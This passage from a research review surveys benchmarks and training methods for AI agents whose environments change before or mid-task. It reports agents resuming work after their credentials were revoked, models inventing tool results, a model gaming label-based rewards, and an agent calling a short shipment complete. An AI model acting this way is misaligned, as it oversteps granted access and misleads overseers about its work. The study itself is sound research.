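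A more serious worry is that GPT-5.5 both built the changed tasks and judged whether they were valid. Several checks address this fairly well. Fixed test scripts decide whether a run passes, so GPT-5.5's judgment doesn't affect the scores. The tasks are solvable, since a reference solution and at least one fresh attempt passed each one. The changes also affect more than GPT-5.5's own way of solving the tasks. Depending on the model and the collection, between 90.7% and 99.0% of runs on changed tasks touched the altered component, and at most 2.7% of successful runs avoided it.

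The checks on realism are weaker, because GPT-5.5 rated changes that it had designed itself. It gave 72% of them a 4 or 5 out of 5 for plausibility. Only 27 of the 345 got the top mark, which the researchers reserved for documented or widely recognised failures. The test also leaves out any change that GPT-5.5 never overcame, which favours GPT-5.5 in the results.

The choice of tasks may have worked against GPT-5.4-mini, which could explain part of the reversal between it and Kimi-2.6. Singh and colleagues selected the 345 pairs from 892 candidates. To get a spread of difficulty, they measured how much each change hurt the performance of GPT-5.4-mini and a weaker model, Ministral-14B, then sampled across low, medium and high losses. If changes that badly hurt GPT-5.4-mini were rare among the candidates, this sampling overrepresented them, and those changes may not hurt Kimi-2.6 as much.

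A change can also make a task harder for an agent with no prior expectations. For example, the package installer that GPT-OSS-120B had to repair had one fault in the original task and two in the changed version. Harder tasks can separate models even when nothing has changed. GPT-5.4-mini trails Kimi-2.6 by 19 points on the unchanged TB-Lite tasks, more than the 13 points between them on the changed Endless Terminals tasks. Both models score close to the maximum on the original Endless Terminals tasks, so those tasks were probably too easy to reveal a difference that already existed.

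Difficulty explains less of the result on Terminal-Bench 2, where the two models both start at about 75% and end 15 points apart. On Endless Terminals, most of the gap closed when the researchers told agents in the instructions what had changed. AGNI's gap therefore probably comes from both failure to adapt and added difficulty, with failure to adapt accounting for more of it.

### Changes that happen mid-task

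*STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on changes that happen while they are working. Its 227 tasks take place in simulated services, such as a delivery company or an airline booking system. Each task includes a change that takes effect once a set condition is met. In one sample task, an agent ships insulin to a clinic. After the vehicle has left, the clinic shortens its opening hours, and the agent has to notice the new hours and arrange a faster delivery.

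The triggers depend on time, place or both, and the researchers divide them into nine types. They included a task only if its trigger fired as intended and the original plan then failed. In 30 of the tasks, the goal cannot be achieved after the change, and the right response is to tell the user.

Claude Opus 4.6 got the highest overall score, 35.39%. It solved 41.8% of the easy tasks, 31.3% of the medium ones and 23.7% of the hard ones, and it responded correctly to 52.2% of the impossible ones. GPT-5.4 (34.5%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (33.2%) were close behind. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 32.2%, but its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored only 26.3%. This drop is evidence against the idea that better models automatically adapt better.

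These scores may look much worse than AGNI's just because the tasks are hard, rather than because mid-task changes are much harder to handle than pre-task ones. To check, Hui and colleagues removed the triggers, rewrote the success criteria to match and ran four models again. All four did better without the triggers, and their ranking changed substantially.

So the changes do lower scores, and the reordering is what a separate ability would produce. The size of the effect is less clear, because the text gives only the direction of the difference. For example, a model that scores 35% with triggers fails mostly because of the changes if it scores 90% without them, but if it scores 45% without them, it would have failed most of the tasks anyway.

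Other results in the paper suggest that the amount of replanning a change requires has a large effect on performance. Every task contains a change, but models consistently did well on some of the nine types of change and badly on others. They coped with an expired deadline or a vehicle at the wrong depot, but did much worse when one failure caused others elsewhere or when they had to reorder priorities. These differences should be smaller if the main obstacle were accepting that something had changed.

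Flawed tasks may also lower the scores. AGNI keeps a task only if a fresh attempt solves the changed version. Hui and colleagues describe checks that confirm the old plan fails, but these don't require any agent to complete the task after the change. If no agent could solve a task, or the tests graded it wrongly, the result would look the same as a failure to adapt. The best model given eight attempts at each task failed every attempt on more than half of them.

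The insulin example is inconsistent. The user's goal is delivery before 8:00, but the success criteria allow delivery until 10:00, and the clinic's new closing time is noon in one part of the design and 10:00 in another. Three people reviewed the final tasks, and their review should have caught many such problems, though perhaps not all.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also report that rankings shift under changing conditions, but their evidence is weaker than their argument. In their grid game, an agent that can see only nearby squares has to collect three keys and leave through a door. Meanwhile, dangerous squares spread, movement becomes more or less reliable, and the game sometimes moves the agent somewhere else. Weaker models occasionally outperformed stronger ones. On an 8-by-8 board, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded in 42% of games and Gemini 3 Pro in 28%. On a 10-by-10 board, GPT-5 mini succeeded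 in 30% and GPT-5.2 in 26%.

Each of these figures comes from 50 games, so the differences are seven games and two games, and chance could easily produce either. The main results also combine the changes with faulty observations and hidden rules, so they can't isolate the effect of change. The first scheduled shift comes at step 25, but GPT-5 mini's wins on the smallest board took 23 steps on average, so many of those games ended before the shift.

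### Three ways to fail after a trigger

Hui and colleagues compared successful and failed runs and identified three recurring failures. Agents continued with the old plan after the environment had changed (stale-state execution), misdiagnosed the change, or failed to verify that the new plan achieved the original goal.

In their traced example of stale-state execution, an agent has to start watering one section of a farm field at 7:00, using three valves. It looks up the section and finds that only one of the valves belongs to that section, and that this valve is already open. It assumes a watering schedule must exist and requests one under a guessed name. The system replies that it has no such schedule. The agent tries more than 20 other names with the same result, then gives up and starts reassigning and closing valves, without ever considering creating a schedule.

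The agent in this loop never saw a schedule, and no trigger fires anywhere in the trace, so its belief seems to have been false from the start rather than stale in the strict sense. Hui and colleagues call stale-state execution a dominant failure, but if that category includes cases like this one, their finding doesn't tell us how common stale beliefs are.

Their example of misdiagnosis is closer to one. An agent is booking a trip from Shanghai to Paris through Amsterdam when a new transit rule makes the passenger ineligible for that route. The booking system rejects the request and gives ineligibility as the reason. The agent treats this as a formatting problem and tries again with the passenger and flight numbers written differently. Then it suspects a temporary fault, confirms that the flight still has seats and retries. Eventually it switches to a route through Frankfurt, where the same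 rule applies. The original plan was sound when the agent made it, and the agent received a fairly clear message that it no longer was.

In the example of missing verification, an agent is handling an order for 500 doses of vaccine when a cold-storage failure at the main warehouse cancels the delivery. The agent finds 320 doses at a second warehouse, sends them and reports that the task is complete. The shipment is 180 doses short, and the agent never checked a third warehouse that had 200.

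### Tools that stop working mid-session

To separate the effect of change from the effect of difficulty, a test must change the task without making it harder or easier. Psychologists do this with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person sorts cards by a rule such as colour or shape and learns the rule only from the examiner saying "right" or "wrong". The examiner then changes the rule without warning. The new rule is no harder than the old one, so the only new difficulty is to stop using the old rule and find the new one.

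Ye (2026) adapted the idea for agents in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*. The agent handles 90 requests to arrange meetings in a single session. It has three groups of tools that do the same job, finding a free time, and take the same inputs. Only one group works at any moment. The names and descriptions don't indicate which one, and a call to any other group returns only a failure notice.

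Group A works for the first 15 requests, and then group B takes over. After request 40, Ye saves the session and continues it in three ways: B keeps working, A starts working again, or C works for the first time. All three continuations share the same history, so any difference between them comes from the change or from chance. After request 65, Ye again splits the two continuations in which the working group changed.

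The table shows the share of the 25 requests after the first split that each of four models completed. A request counts as complete if the agent called at least one working tool and the supporting tools it needed, and took no forbidden action such as sending an email without permission. Each figure comes from 16 sessions.

| Model | B keeps working | A works again | C works for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
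| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

MiMo and GPT-5.5 score almost the same when nothing changes, but they differ by 27 points when group C takes over. Added difficulty can't explain this gap, since a tool in group C is as easy to use as one in group B and the agent only has to try it. Of all the results in these studies, this one most clearly supports the view that adapting to change is a partly separate ability, and the change does happen mid-task.

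MiMo had never stopped using group A, so its 99% when A came back isn't evidence of perfect adaptation. Just before the switch, only 41% of its calls for a free time went to group B, even though B was the only group that worked.

It therefore matters whether an agent has come to rely on the old state, and Ye's sessions provide a count of this that ordinary logs lack. DeepSeek had settled on group B in 12 of its 16 sessions, meaning that at least 80% of its calls went there just before the change. Gemini had settled on B in 10. In those sessions, after C replaced B, DeepSeek called no working tool on 36% of requests, and Gemini called none on 71%. In nearly all of these cases, they went back to B. These cases meet the requirements for a stale belief, since B had worked, the agent had relied on it, and it no longer worked. GPT-5.5 and MiMo had each settled on B in only two sessions, too few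 to give a useful rate.

In a log from one DeepSeek session, the behaviour looks more like a habit than a considered belief. The agent never switched away from group A. At request 41, when group A's tools had been failing for 25 requests, it called two of them, noted "All failed.", took a time and a room from the supporting tools and drafted the invitation. It did not try to find out why the tools had failed, and it handled the following requests the same way.

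The first agent may not have needed a working tool. In another DeepSeek session, a working tool returned the same time and room that the first agent had proposed without one, but Ye's check still counts the first agent's request as incomplete. Some of the failures in the table may have been harmless to the user, and an agent that can get by without a tool has little reason to look for a replacement. Real tools also seldom come in three interchangeable sets, so the percentages shouldn't be read as rates for ordinary work.

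Ye's main measure, set-shifting accuracy, is stricter than completion. It takes the share of calls that go to the working group after each change, *s*, and multiplies the shares together:

$$\Phi = \prod_{k=1}^{K} s_k$$

A low score can mean that an agent is stuck, or that it is hedging by calling one tool from each group on every request. A hedging agent has a share of one third after each change, so over two changes it scores 1/9, or 0.11, even though it completes every request. GPT-5.5 behaves somewhat like this, which is why it scores only 0.14 when C takes over despite completing 87% of requests.

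Ye then added a short instruction to the prompt telling the models to reuse the tool that succeeded last and to switch groups as soon as it failed. GPT-5.5's average score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74. MiMo's rose only from 0.13 to 0.15, and Gemini's from 0.25 to 0.32. In a few further sessions, Ye replaced the bare failure notice with a message that the tool was temporarily unavailable, which made almost no difference to GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek.

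GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek switched tools cleanly once the prompt told them to, so they evidently had the ability already but didn't use it by default. That is a smaller problem than lacking the ability. MiMo and Gemini fit the idea of a missing ability better, because the instruction hardly helped them. They are also the two lowest-ranked of the four models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of public benchmarks. This is the pattern to expect if the ability to adapt grows with general capability, but four models are too few to settle the question.

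## The view that the failures fade as models improve and reason longer

If the ability to adapt grows with general capability, stale beliefs should cause less trouble with each generation of models, even if nobody works on the problem directly. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, come closest to arguing this. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, they found that models were completing increasingly long tasks, and they attribute much of the progress to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. However, they were writing about software tasks in general and did not set out to test how agents cope when the environment changes mid-task.

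### What long tasks require

METR's measure of progress is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The length of a task is the time that skilled people need for it. Kwa and colleagues collected such times for 170 tasks, ran each model about eight times on each task, and fitted a curve to the results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

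Here *t* is the time people need, *h* is the model's horizon, *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *σ* is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is one half. GPT-4 1106, a version from late 2023, had a horizon of about 9 minutes, o1 had 39 minutes and o3 had 110. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

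An agent can hardly get through that much work without something going wrong, and the horizon counts the agent's own recovery during a run, as *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes. Suppose, for illustration, that a task contains one serious surprise per hour of human work, and that the agent fails the task unless it recovers from all of them. If it recovers from each with probability *r*, then completing a 27-hour task half the time requires

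$$r^{27} = 0.5, \quad\text{so}\quad r = 0.5^{1/27} \approx 0.975$$

A model with a one-hour horizon needs an *r* of only 0.5. If the agent also sometimes fails for other reasons, *r* has to be higher.

The horizons are uncertain, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact figure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% interval is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and had often estimated the human times for them. Even a horizon of 5.3 hours would require an *r* of about 0.88. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-analyzed METR's data and found that a systematic error in the human times could change a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

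The argument's main weakness is that these tasks contain few surprises caused by outside changes. Kwa and colleagues say that their environments typically don't change much unless the agent changes them, so most surprises come from the agent's own mistakes or from things it hadn't yet looked at. An agent that never rechecked an old observation would lose very little on such tasks, and might even save time.

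The researchers checked whether models improved more slowly on less tidy tasks. They scored most of their tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", one of which was an environment that changes while the agent does nothing. Each additional kind lowered the success rate by about 8%, but models improved just as fast on the messier tasks. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half.

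This is a good reason to expect some of the progress to carry over to changing environments. However, the score combines a changing environment with 15 other features, and the average task had only about three of the 16. A model could improve a great deal on the messier half of the tasks without getting better at handling change.

Progress also looks weaker where success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, in METR's 2026 update, models designed new tests for AI systems and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. A mid-task change can put an agent in a similar position because, if no error appears, the agent has to judge for itself whether what it saw earlier still holds.

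### Fewer loops and more early exits

Kwa and colleagues also read 31 randomly chosen failed runs by GPT-4 1106 and 32 by o1, and assigned each run one main cause of failure.

| Cause of failure | GPT-4 1106 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Abandoning the task too early | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
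| Other | 1 | 1 |

Repeated actions fell from 39% of the failures to 6%, a drop too large to explain by chance. In the transcripts, GPT-4 Turbo put a stray backslash into a program and tried many times to repair it before giving up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also damaged a file through several failed edits, but then changed its approach and rewrote the whole file.

But early abandonment doubled, so newer models may quit where older ones looped. The counts alone aren't enough to tell, because o1 fails less often overall. On HCAST, the largest of METR's task sets, GPT-4 1106 succeeded in 30% of runs and o1 in 54%. If the sampled failures are typical of that set, loops fell from about 27% of all runs to 3%, while early abandonment rose from 18% to 23%. Earlier quitting would then explain only a small part of the fall in loops.

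For stale beliefs, though, early abandonment may be worse than looping. It includes submitting an answer without checking it or before reading everything needed, so the agent may stop before it sees any evidence of a change. An unchecked answer also looks like finished work, which makes it harder to notice than a loop that shows up in the log and on the bill.

In one of METR's experiments, a task asked for a fact from "the AR report", but the file used the name "ARA report". o1 often searched for "AR report", found nothing and guessed the answer, and it succeeded in 34% of runs. The researchers then gave the files meaningless names and stopped mentioning the report's title. People needed more than twice as long to do this version, but o1's success rate rose to 50% because without the title it searched more widely. Nothing changed during these runs, so o1's assumption was false from the start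 rather than stale. However, an agent looking for a file that someone had just renamed would get the same empty result.

The comparison between the two models is also seriously confounded because METR ran them in different scaffolds. GPT-4 1106 wrote one command at a time. At each step, o1 wrote six possible commands, three of them without regard to its current plan, then scored them, and the scaffold ran the highest-scoring one. This design makes any model less likely to repeat itself. METR changed the scaffold because o1 seemed to struggle with using tools and responding to feedback from the environment, which counts against citing o1 as proof that models adapt better.

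o1 may also have been less far ahead than its horizon suggests. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes. Most of the distance from 9 minutes to 39 lies in that range. The smaller the real gap in ability, the more of the fall in loops the scaffold might explain.

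Some more recent models appear less prone to quitting early. When Singh and colleagues changed tasks before the run, the models that adapted best also kept going longer. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.5, Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash took between 1.4 and 2.2 more turns on average on the changed tasks than on the originals, and used the extra turns to find another approach. GPT-OSS-120B, Grok-4.20 and Mistral-Large-3 added less than one turn and more often retried a failed approach, so the weaker models could both loop and stop early.

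### Older and newer penetration-testing agents

Penetration testing offers a second comparison across generations. In *Big Enough to Break Out*, Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of PentestGPT, the system that keeps its plan in a task tree. The older version, which needs a person to carry out its commands, ran Kimi K2.5, a model anyone can download, while the newer version works by itself and ran Claude Opus 4.8. Both attacked three public practice machines, which the researchers did not change during a run. For two of the machines, the researchers divided the attack into 14 steps and gave credit for a step only if the log contained direct evidence of it.

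| Practice machine | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| Metasploitable 2 | 5 of 5 runs succeeded | 3 of 3 |
| Bob | 0 of 1 (7 of 14 steps) | 3 of 3 |
| Tr0ll | 0 of 2 (9 and 7 of 14 steps) | 3 of 3 |

The newer system also succeeded in all eight runs in which it had an extra memory, so every admitted trial was a success. Lovelace and colleagues excluded a run if the target failed, the network went down, the software crashed, the model's provider refused a request or a budget ran out while the agent was still making progress. These exclusions make sense for a study of how well agents reason about an attack. But a failed target or a lost connection is also a mid-task change, so the rule removes events that would test how an agent responds to such a change.

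The older system's three stalls resemble the unproductive paths that Happe and Cito found. On Bob, the agent gained limited access and then spent about six rounds on variations of one idea for getting full control. In one run on Tr0ll, it found a file whose name was the password, but it mistook the decoy text inside for the password and spent about ten rounds guessing. In the other Tr0ll run, it did forget some of its earlier work and repeated it, but the run finally stopped because the agent mistook a web address it had discovered for a location in a program's memory.

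Lovelace and colleagues conclude that these runs failed because of how the agent chose a hypothesis and stuck to it, not because it had lost evidence. They tested the memory explanation by giving both systems notes on what each had already examined. The notes didn't improve outcomes and nearly tripled the older system's reasoning time per round. This is weak evidence against the memory explanation in general, because the newer system never repeated an identical task in these runs and so had no forgetting for the notes to correct.

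If commitment to a wrong hypothesis is the main obstacle, models that plan better should overcome it, and they might also drop stale beliefs more readily. But the older agent's wrong ideas had never been true. An agent whose password has been revoked has better grounds for its belief than one that has misread a decoy file, because the password used to work.

The newer system, running the later model Claude Opus 5, also got stuck on a harder target, a machine that requires a much longer chain of steps. All three runs used up their 60 decisions without breaking in. The agent spent nearly all of its 56 to 59 tasks per run listing and testing what the machine exposed. The final records show no break-in attempts in two runs and four failed attempts in the third. In each run, the agent returned 20 to 25 times to the same two parts of the machine, each time after new evidence and with a slightly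 different task. Because it never set itself the same task twice, counting repeated commands would not detect this kind of stall.

A real mid-task change occurred in one of these runs when the computer hosting the target crashed. The researchers continued on a fresh copy of the target and rolled back the agent's records, which also deleted a break-in attempt the agent had planned. The run therefore doesn't show how the agent would have handled the crash.

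The comparison also can't show how much of the progress came from the model, because the scaffold, the memory and the degree of autonomy changed too. Both models may also have read published solutions for the three practice machines. The newer scaffold accepts an observation only if it matches real output word for word, and that check alone would make it harder for an agent to record access it never had, as Henke's workers might have done.

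Incident reports from 2026 describe agents that resumed work after someone revoked their credentials, so at least some recent agents can keep working after a mid-task change outside the laboratory.

### More reasoning before each action

A model can also improve without a new generation by reasoning longer before it acts. This could plausibly help with stale beliefs, because an agent rereads its whole history every round, and a model that answers at once may simply continue the pattern it finds there. *The Ineliminable Anchor* describes experiments that gave models the plan and the knowledge they needed and measured their accuracy at each step. Earlier errors in the history made later errors more likely for models that didn't reason first, but Qwen3 with reasoning switched on stayed fairly stable even at turn 100. Those errors were the models' own, but outdated information in the history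 might mislead a model in much the same way.

Singh and colleagues tested the idea on their changed Endless Terminals tasks. The last column below, calculated from their scores, shows the share of its original score that each model lost after the change.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | Low | 85.4% | 41.5% | 51% |
| | Medium | 91.4% | 53.8% | 41% |
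| | High | 94.5% | 61.9% | 34% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Low | 75.0% | 22.2% | 70% |
| | Medium | 78.6% | 29.4% | 63% |
| | High | 84.2% | 35.3% | 58% |
| Kimi-2.6 | None | 83.0% | 65.5% | 21% |
| | Low | 90.1% | 72.7% | 19% |
| | Medium | 92.7% | 74.7% | 19% |
| | High | 91.8% | 70.8% | 23% |

GPT-5.4-mini's results are the best evidence that reasoning helps specifically with adaptation. From low to high effort, it gained 20.4 points on the changed tasks but only 9.1 on the originals, though part of that difference may be because its original score had little room to rise. GPT-OSS-120B gained 13.1 points on the changed tasks and 9.2 on the originals, so most of its improvement appears to be general. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort and lost about four points on the changed tasks at high effort, which Singh and colleagues suggest may be due to overthinking.

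Extra reasoning doesn't make up for the differences between models. With no reasoning at all, Kimi scored 65.5% on the changed tasks, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 61.9% at high reasoning effort. On the original tasks, GPT-5.4-mini led by more than 11 points at the same settings. The way the researchers selected tasks may have counted against GPT-5.4-mini, but Kimi has some advantage that doesn't depend on how much it writes before acting.

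All of those changes came before the run. To test changes during the run, Hui and colleagues compared four model families on STT-Arena with reasoning switched on and off. Claude, DeepSeek and GLM did substantially better with reasoning, but Qwen scored almost the same either way. The researchers suspect Qwen's output format is the reason. Without reasoning, Qwen writes a detailed summary that may serve some of the same purpose, and it leaves the summary out when it reasons. If they are right, models benefit from putting the current situation into words, which they can do without a separate reasoning mode.

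### What repeated attempts show

Hui and colleagues also gave three models up to eight attempts at each task and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. All three improved a lot, and the gaps between them narrowed. The researchers take this as a sign that the models fail partly because they don't explore enough possible solutions, rather than because of a fundamental limit. If they are right, the models can already succeed some of the time, and better training or more computing power could make them reliable.

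But even with eight attempts, the best model solved fewer than half of the tasks. The top score for a single attempt was about 35%. If every attempt at every task had that chance of success, independently of the others, eight attempts would solve

$$1 - (1 - 0.35)^8 \approx 97\%$$

of the tasks. The real result is so much lower because the failures concentrate on the same tasks. A model solves some tasks quite often and others almost never. As noted earlier, some of the unsolved ones may be faulty, but for the rest, luck and persistence are evidently not enough.

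Allowing repeated attempts also makes success easier than it would be in deployment, because each attempt starts in a fresh copy of the environment and a checker identifies any success afterwards. A deployed agent that has already sent a shipment to the wrong place can't start over, and it may not know which of its eight plans would work.

### Successive models on changing tasks

Testing the view directly would require running successive versions of a model on the same mid-task changes, with the scaffold and reasoning effort held constant. STT-Arena comes closest, although it was designed for a different purpose. Its comparisons between large and small models favour the view and show that general capability matters. GPT-5.4 scored 34.5%, the smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored 12.9%, and Llama-3.1-8B, an older and much smaller model, scored 5.1%.

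There is less evidence from comparing model versions, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored lower than DeepSeek-V3.2, which counts against the view. But one pair of models can't establish a trend, and a gap of about six points on 227 tasks could be partly due to chance. Stronger models have since replaced all of these. If they scored much higher without having been trained on tasks of this kind, that would be strong evidence for the view.

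## The view that training data and agent software cause the failures

A third explanation is that agents keep acting on old beliefs because developers train them in environments that don't change mid-task, then run them in software that keeps no record of what is currently true. If so, better training data or better software should fix much of the problem without a more capable model. Training on changing tasks does raise scores, which supports this view. Hui and colleagues trained a model with only 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on such tasks, and it did about as well on STT-Arena as some models many times its size.

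### Learning from runs in which nothing goes wrong

Developers mostly train agents in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example runs. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training makes the choices that led to success more likely. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, compared the two by training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to look up places and do simple calculations with simulated tools. They then altered the tools. In one test, calling a familiar tool returned a notice that it was obsolete and the name of its replacement. The tool was apparently already obsolete when the agent first called it, so the change came before the task began.

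The fine-tuned model often treated the reply as a success, made up a result and continued with its original plan. The model trained by reinforcement learning switched to the new tool. Lv and colleagues suggest that the models differed because tool replies in clean example runs always confirm the preceding action, so a model can learn to reproduce the runs without using the replies. In reinforcement learning, a model that ignores an error tends to fail the task and lose the reward.

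Before fine-tuning, the model's accuracy in this test was 8.5 points below the baseline for unchanged tools. After 200 steps of fine-tuning on clean runs, it was 48.2 points below. Part of the increase may reflect that a higher score has further to fall, but the invented results suggest that the model had also learned to ignore what the tools returned. The researchers then altered 30% of the example runs so that something went wrong and the agent responded correctly. After 800 steps, this cut the shortfall from 45.3 points to 5.3.

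Reinforcement learning had a different weakness. When a necessary tool failed permanently and no alternative existed, the trained model often acknowledged the failure but still invented an answer. Every training task had an answer, so training never rewarded the model for giving up.

### Retraining on changed tasks

Singh and colleagues ran a more controlled test of the training data, using reinforcement learning throughout. They split 8,000 Endless Terminals tasks into two halves and used AGNI to make a changed version of every task in one half. They then built three training sets of equal size. One contained only original tasks. The "unpaired" set combined changed tasks from one half with original tasks from the other, and the "paired" set contained both versions of the same tasks. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on each set and tested it on unseen tasks.

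| Training | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Gap in points | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 | 80% |
| Original tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 | 80% |
| Unpaired | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 | 51% |
| Paired | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 | 51% |
| Paired, with the model naming its intent | 64.3% | 37.9% | 26.4 | 41% |

Ordinary training in a static environment widened the gap from 29.2 to 45.8 points, but the model adapted no worse in relative terms, since it lost 80% of its score both before and after training. The experiment therefore shows that static training does little to fix the failures, but not that it causes them.

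Training on the unpaired set, which included changed tasks, raised the score on changed tasks by 16.5 points over ordinary training and left the score on original tasks almost the same. The training sets were the same size, so the gain can't have come from more data.

In the last row of the table, the model had to label each command with its purpose: execute, inspect, diagnose, revise or verify. The instructions also explained when each purpose was appropriate, such as diagnosing after an unexpected result. Adding these instructions to the model already trained on the paired set raised its score on changed tasks from 29.5% to 32.6%, and training with them from the start raised it to 37.9%. The labels also improved performance on the original tasks, so they probably help with careful work in general as well as with adapting.

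Singh and colleagues also tried giving the model small extra rewards for good process. Two of the three reward schemes barely changed the score (38.0% and 38.8%). The third rewarded the model for trying new fixes after it labelled a step as diagnosis or revision, and the score fell to 25.1%. The model learned to produce the labels. It diagnosed or revised soon after a failure 88% of the time, up from 32%, but the share of its commands that failed rose from 17% to 41%. Because the rewards depended on labels and command patterns, the model could earn them even with a wrong diagnosis.

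They also found that a model can improve on changed tasks without training on them. ECHO, a training method in which the model also learns to predict what the terminal will print, raised the score on changed tasks to 26.3% using only original tasks, nearly matching the unpaired set. Learning to predict a command's output may make a model better at spotting output that doesn't fit, although the experiment didn't test this explanation. The model still scored 62% lower on changed tasks than on the originals, so ECHO wasn't a full substitute for training on changed tasks.

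### Training on changes that happen mid-task

AGNI makes all its changes before the run. Hui and colleagues trained STT-Agent, a small model based on Qwen3-4B, on 2,212 example runs in which the environment changes partway through. A pipeline built on Qwen-3.5-397B, a model roughly 100 times larger, produced these runs.

Even successful runs can contain bad habits, such as several blind retries before the agent finds the right approach. So the researchers had a language model clean up the examples by reordering, deleting or rewriting steps, in three stages:

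1. After a change, prefer steps that work out the cause to blind retries.
2. Have the agent check the current state before it continues.
3. Have the agent confirm that the result meets every requirement before it finishes.

Each stage targets one of the three failures the researchers had identified in STT-Arena. The paper reports that STT-Agent scored 25.11% after fine-tuning on the cleaned runs and 27.17% after further reinforcement learning. In the table below, the scores on solvable tasks are calculated from the paper's results for easy, medium and hard tasks.

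| Version | All tasks | Solvable tasks | Impossible tasks | Average tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 10.57% | 10.7% | 10.0% | 7.63 |
| Fine-tuned on the raw runs | 23.10% | 19.5% | 47.0% | 32.70 |
| Fine-tuned on the cleaned runs | 25.11% | 19.6% | 61.1% | 15.30 |
| With reinforcement learning added | 27.17% | 21.5% | 64.4% | not reported |

The clean-up more than halved the number of calls but made almost no difference on solvable tasks. Nearly all of the gain in score came from the 30 impossible tasks. Recognising that a goal is out of reach is a useful skill, which Lv and colleagues' models lacked until they were trained on examples of it, but it is a different skill from replanning. STT-Agent scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on impossible tasks (64.4% against 52.2%) but lower on solvable ones (21.5% against 32.8%).

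The experiment also lacks the control that Singh and colleagues used. Hui and colleagues didn't train a second model on the same kinds of task without the mid-task changes, so some of the increase from 10.57% to 23.10% may come from practice with the simulated services rather than practice in handling changes.

### Whether a bad record comes before a bad action

The software half of the argument is that the scaffold's history doesn't mark old entries as out of date. If agents fail because they lose track of what is still true, their beliefs about the environment should become less accurate before their actions get worse.

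Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, tested this in three simulations: moving objects between rooms, finding a way through locked doors, and running tools that depend on one another's output. One component of their agent used a written list of facts about the world to choose actions, and another updated the list after each result. The simulator tracked the true state, so the researchers could score the list against it at every step.

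The researchers increased the number of facts the agent had to track until it began to fail. In the object-moving task, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded every time at the smallest size, but never at four times that size or above. Near this boundary, the researchers recorded when the list's average accuracy over a few steps fell below half and when the agent first attempted an impossible action. The drop in accuracy came first in 71% to 78% of the collapsed runs, depending on the model and the simulation. In most of the others, both happened in the same step, and the impossible action came first in at most 3% of runs. Accuracy typically dropped two steps before the impossible action.

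This fits the idea that agents plan badly because they have lost track of the world, but doesn't prove it. An overloaded model might get worse at both jobs, with the errors appearing in the list first. The measure of bad actions also counts only impossible ones. An agent can make several poor but permitted moves before that, so its planning may have failed earlier than the data suggest. The main runs had no outside changes, so a fact could go stale only through the agent's own actions.

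### Accurate records from outside and faulty ones from the model

Researchers can test whether the record matters by replacing it with a correct one. Bernat, Grard and colleagues (2026) did this in *MAGMA-Bench*, using simulated robot missions in which instructions can change and actions can fail during the run. One copy of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, described the state of the mission, and a second copy chose actions from that description. The pair did worse than a single copy that read the full history, whether the description was a free paragraph or a structured list of facts and goals. But when the benchmark supplied an accurate list of completed and remaining goals, the agent did better than the single copy.

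A current, accurate record helps, but the model couldn't write one well enough. If the first copy of the model left something out, the second could not recover it. The copy that kept the structured list also struggled to add and remove entries correctly, which Bernat and colleagues attribute to a lack of training for that task.

*KEEPER* (2026) gives an example of how such a record goes wrong. An agent's written memory placed the agent in the bathroom and described a metal pot as containing an unknown substance. The next observation showed a kitchen and an empty pot. The agent corrected the location but kept the claim about the pot through several more updates, even though it repeatedly saw that the pot was empty. Because the pot was empty throughout the recorded steps, the example shows a false belief persisting rather than a true one going stale.

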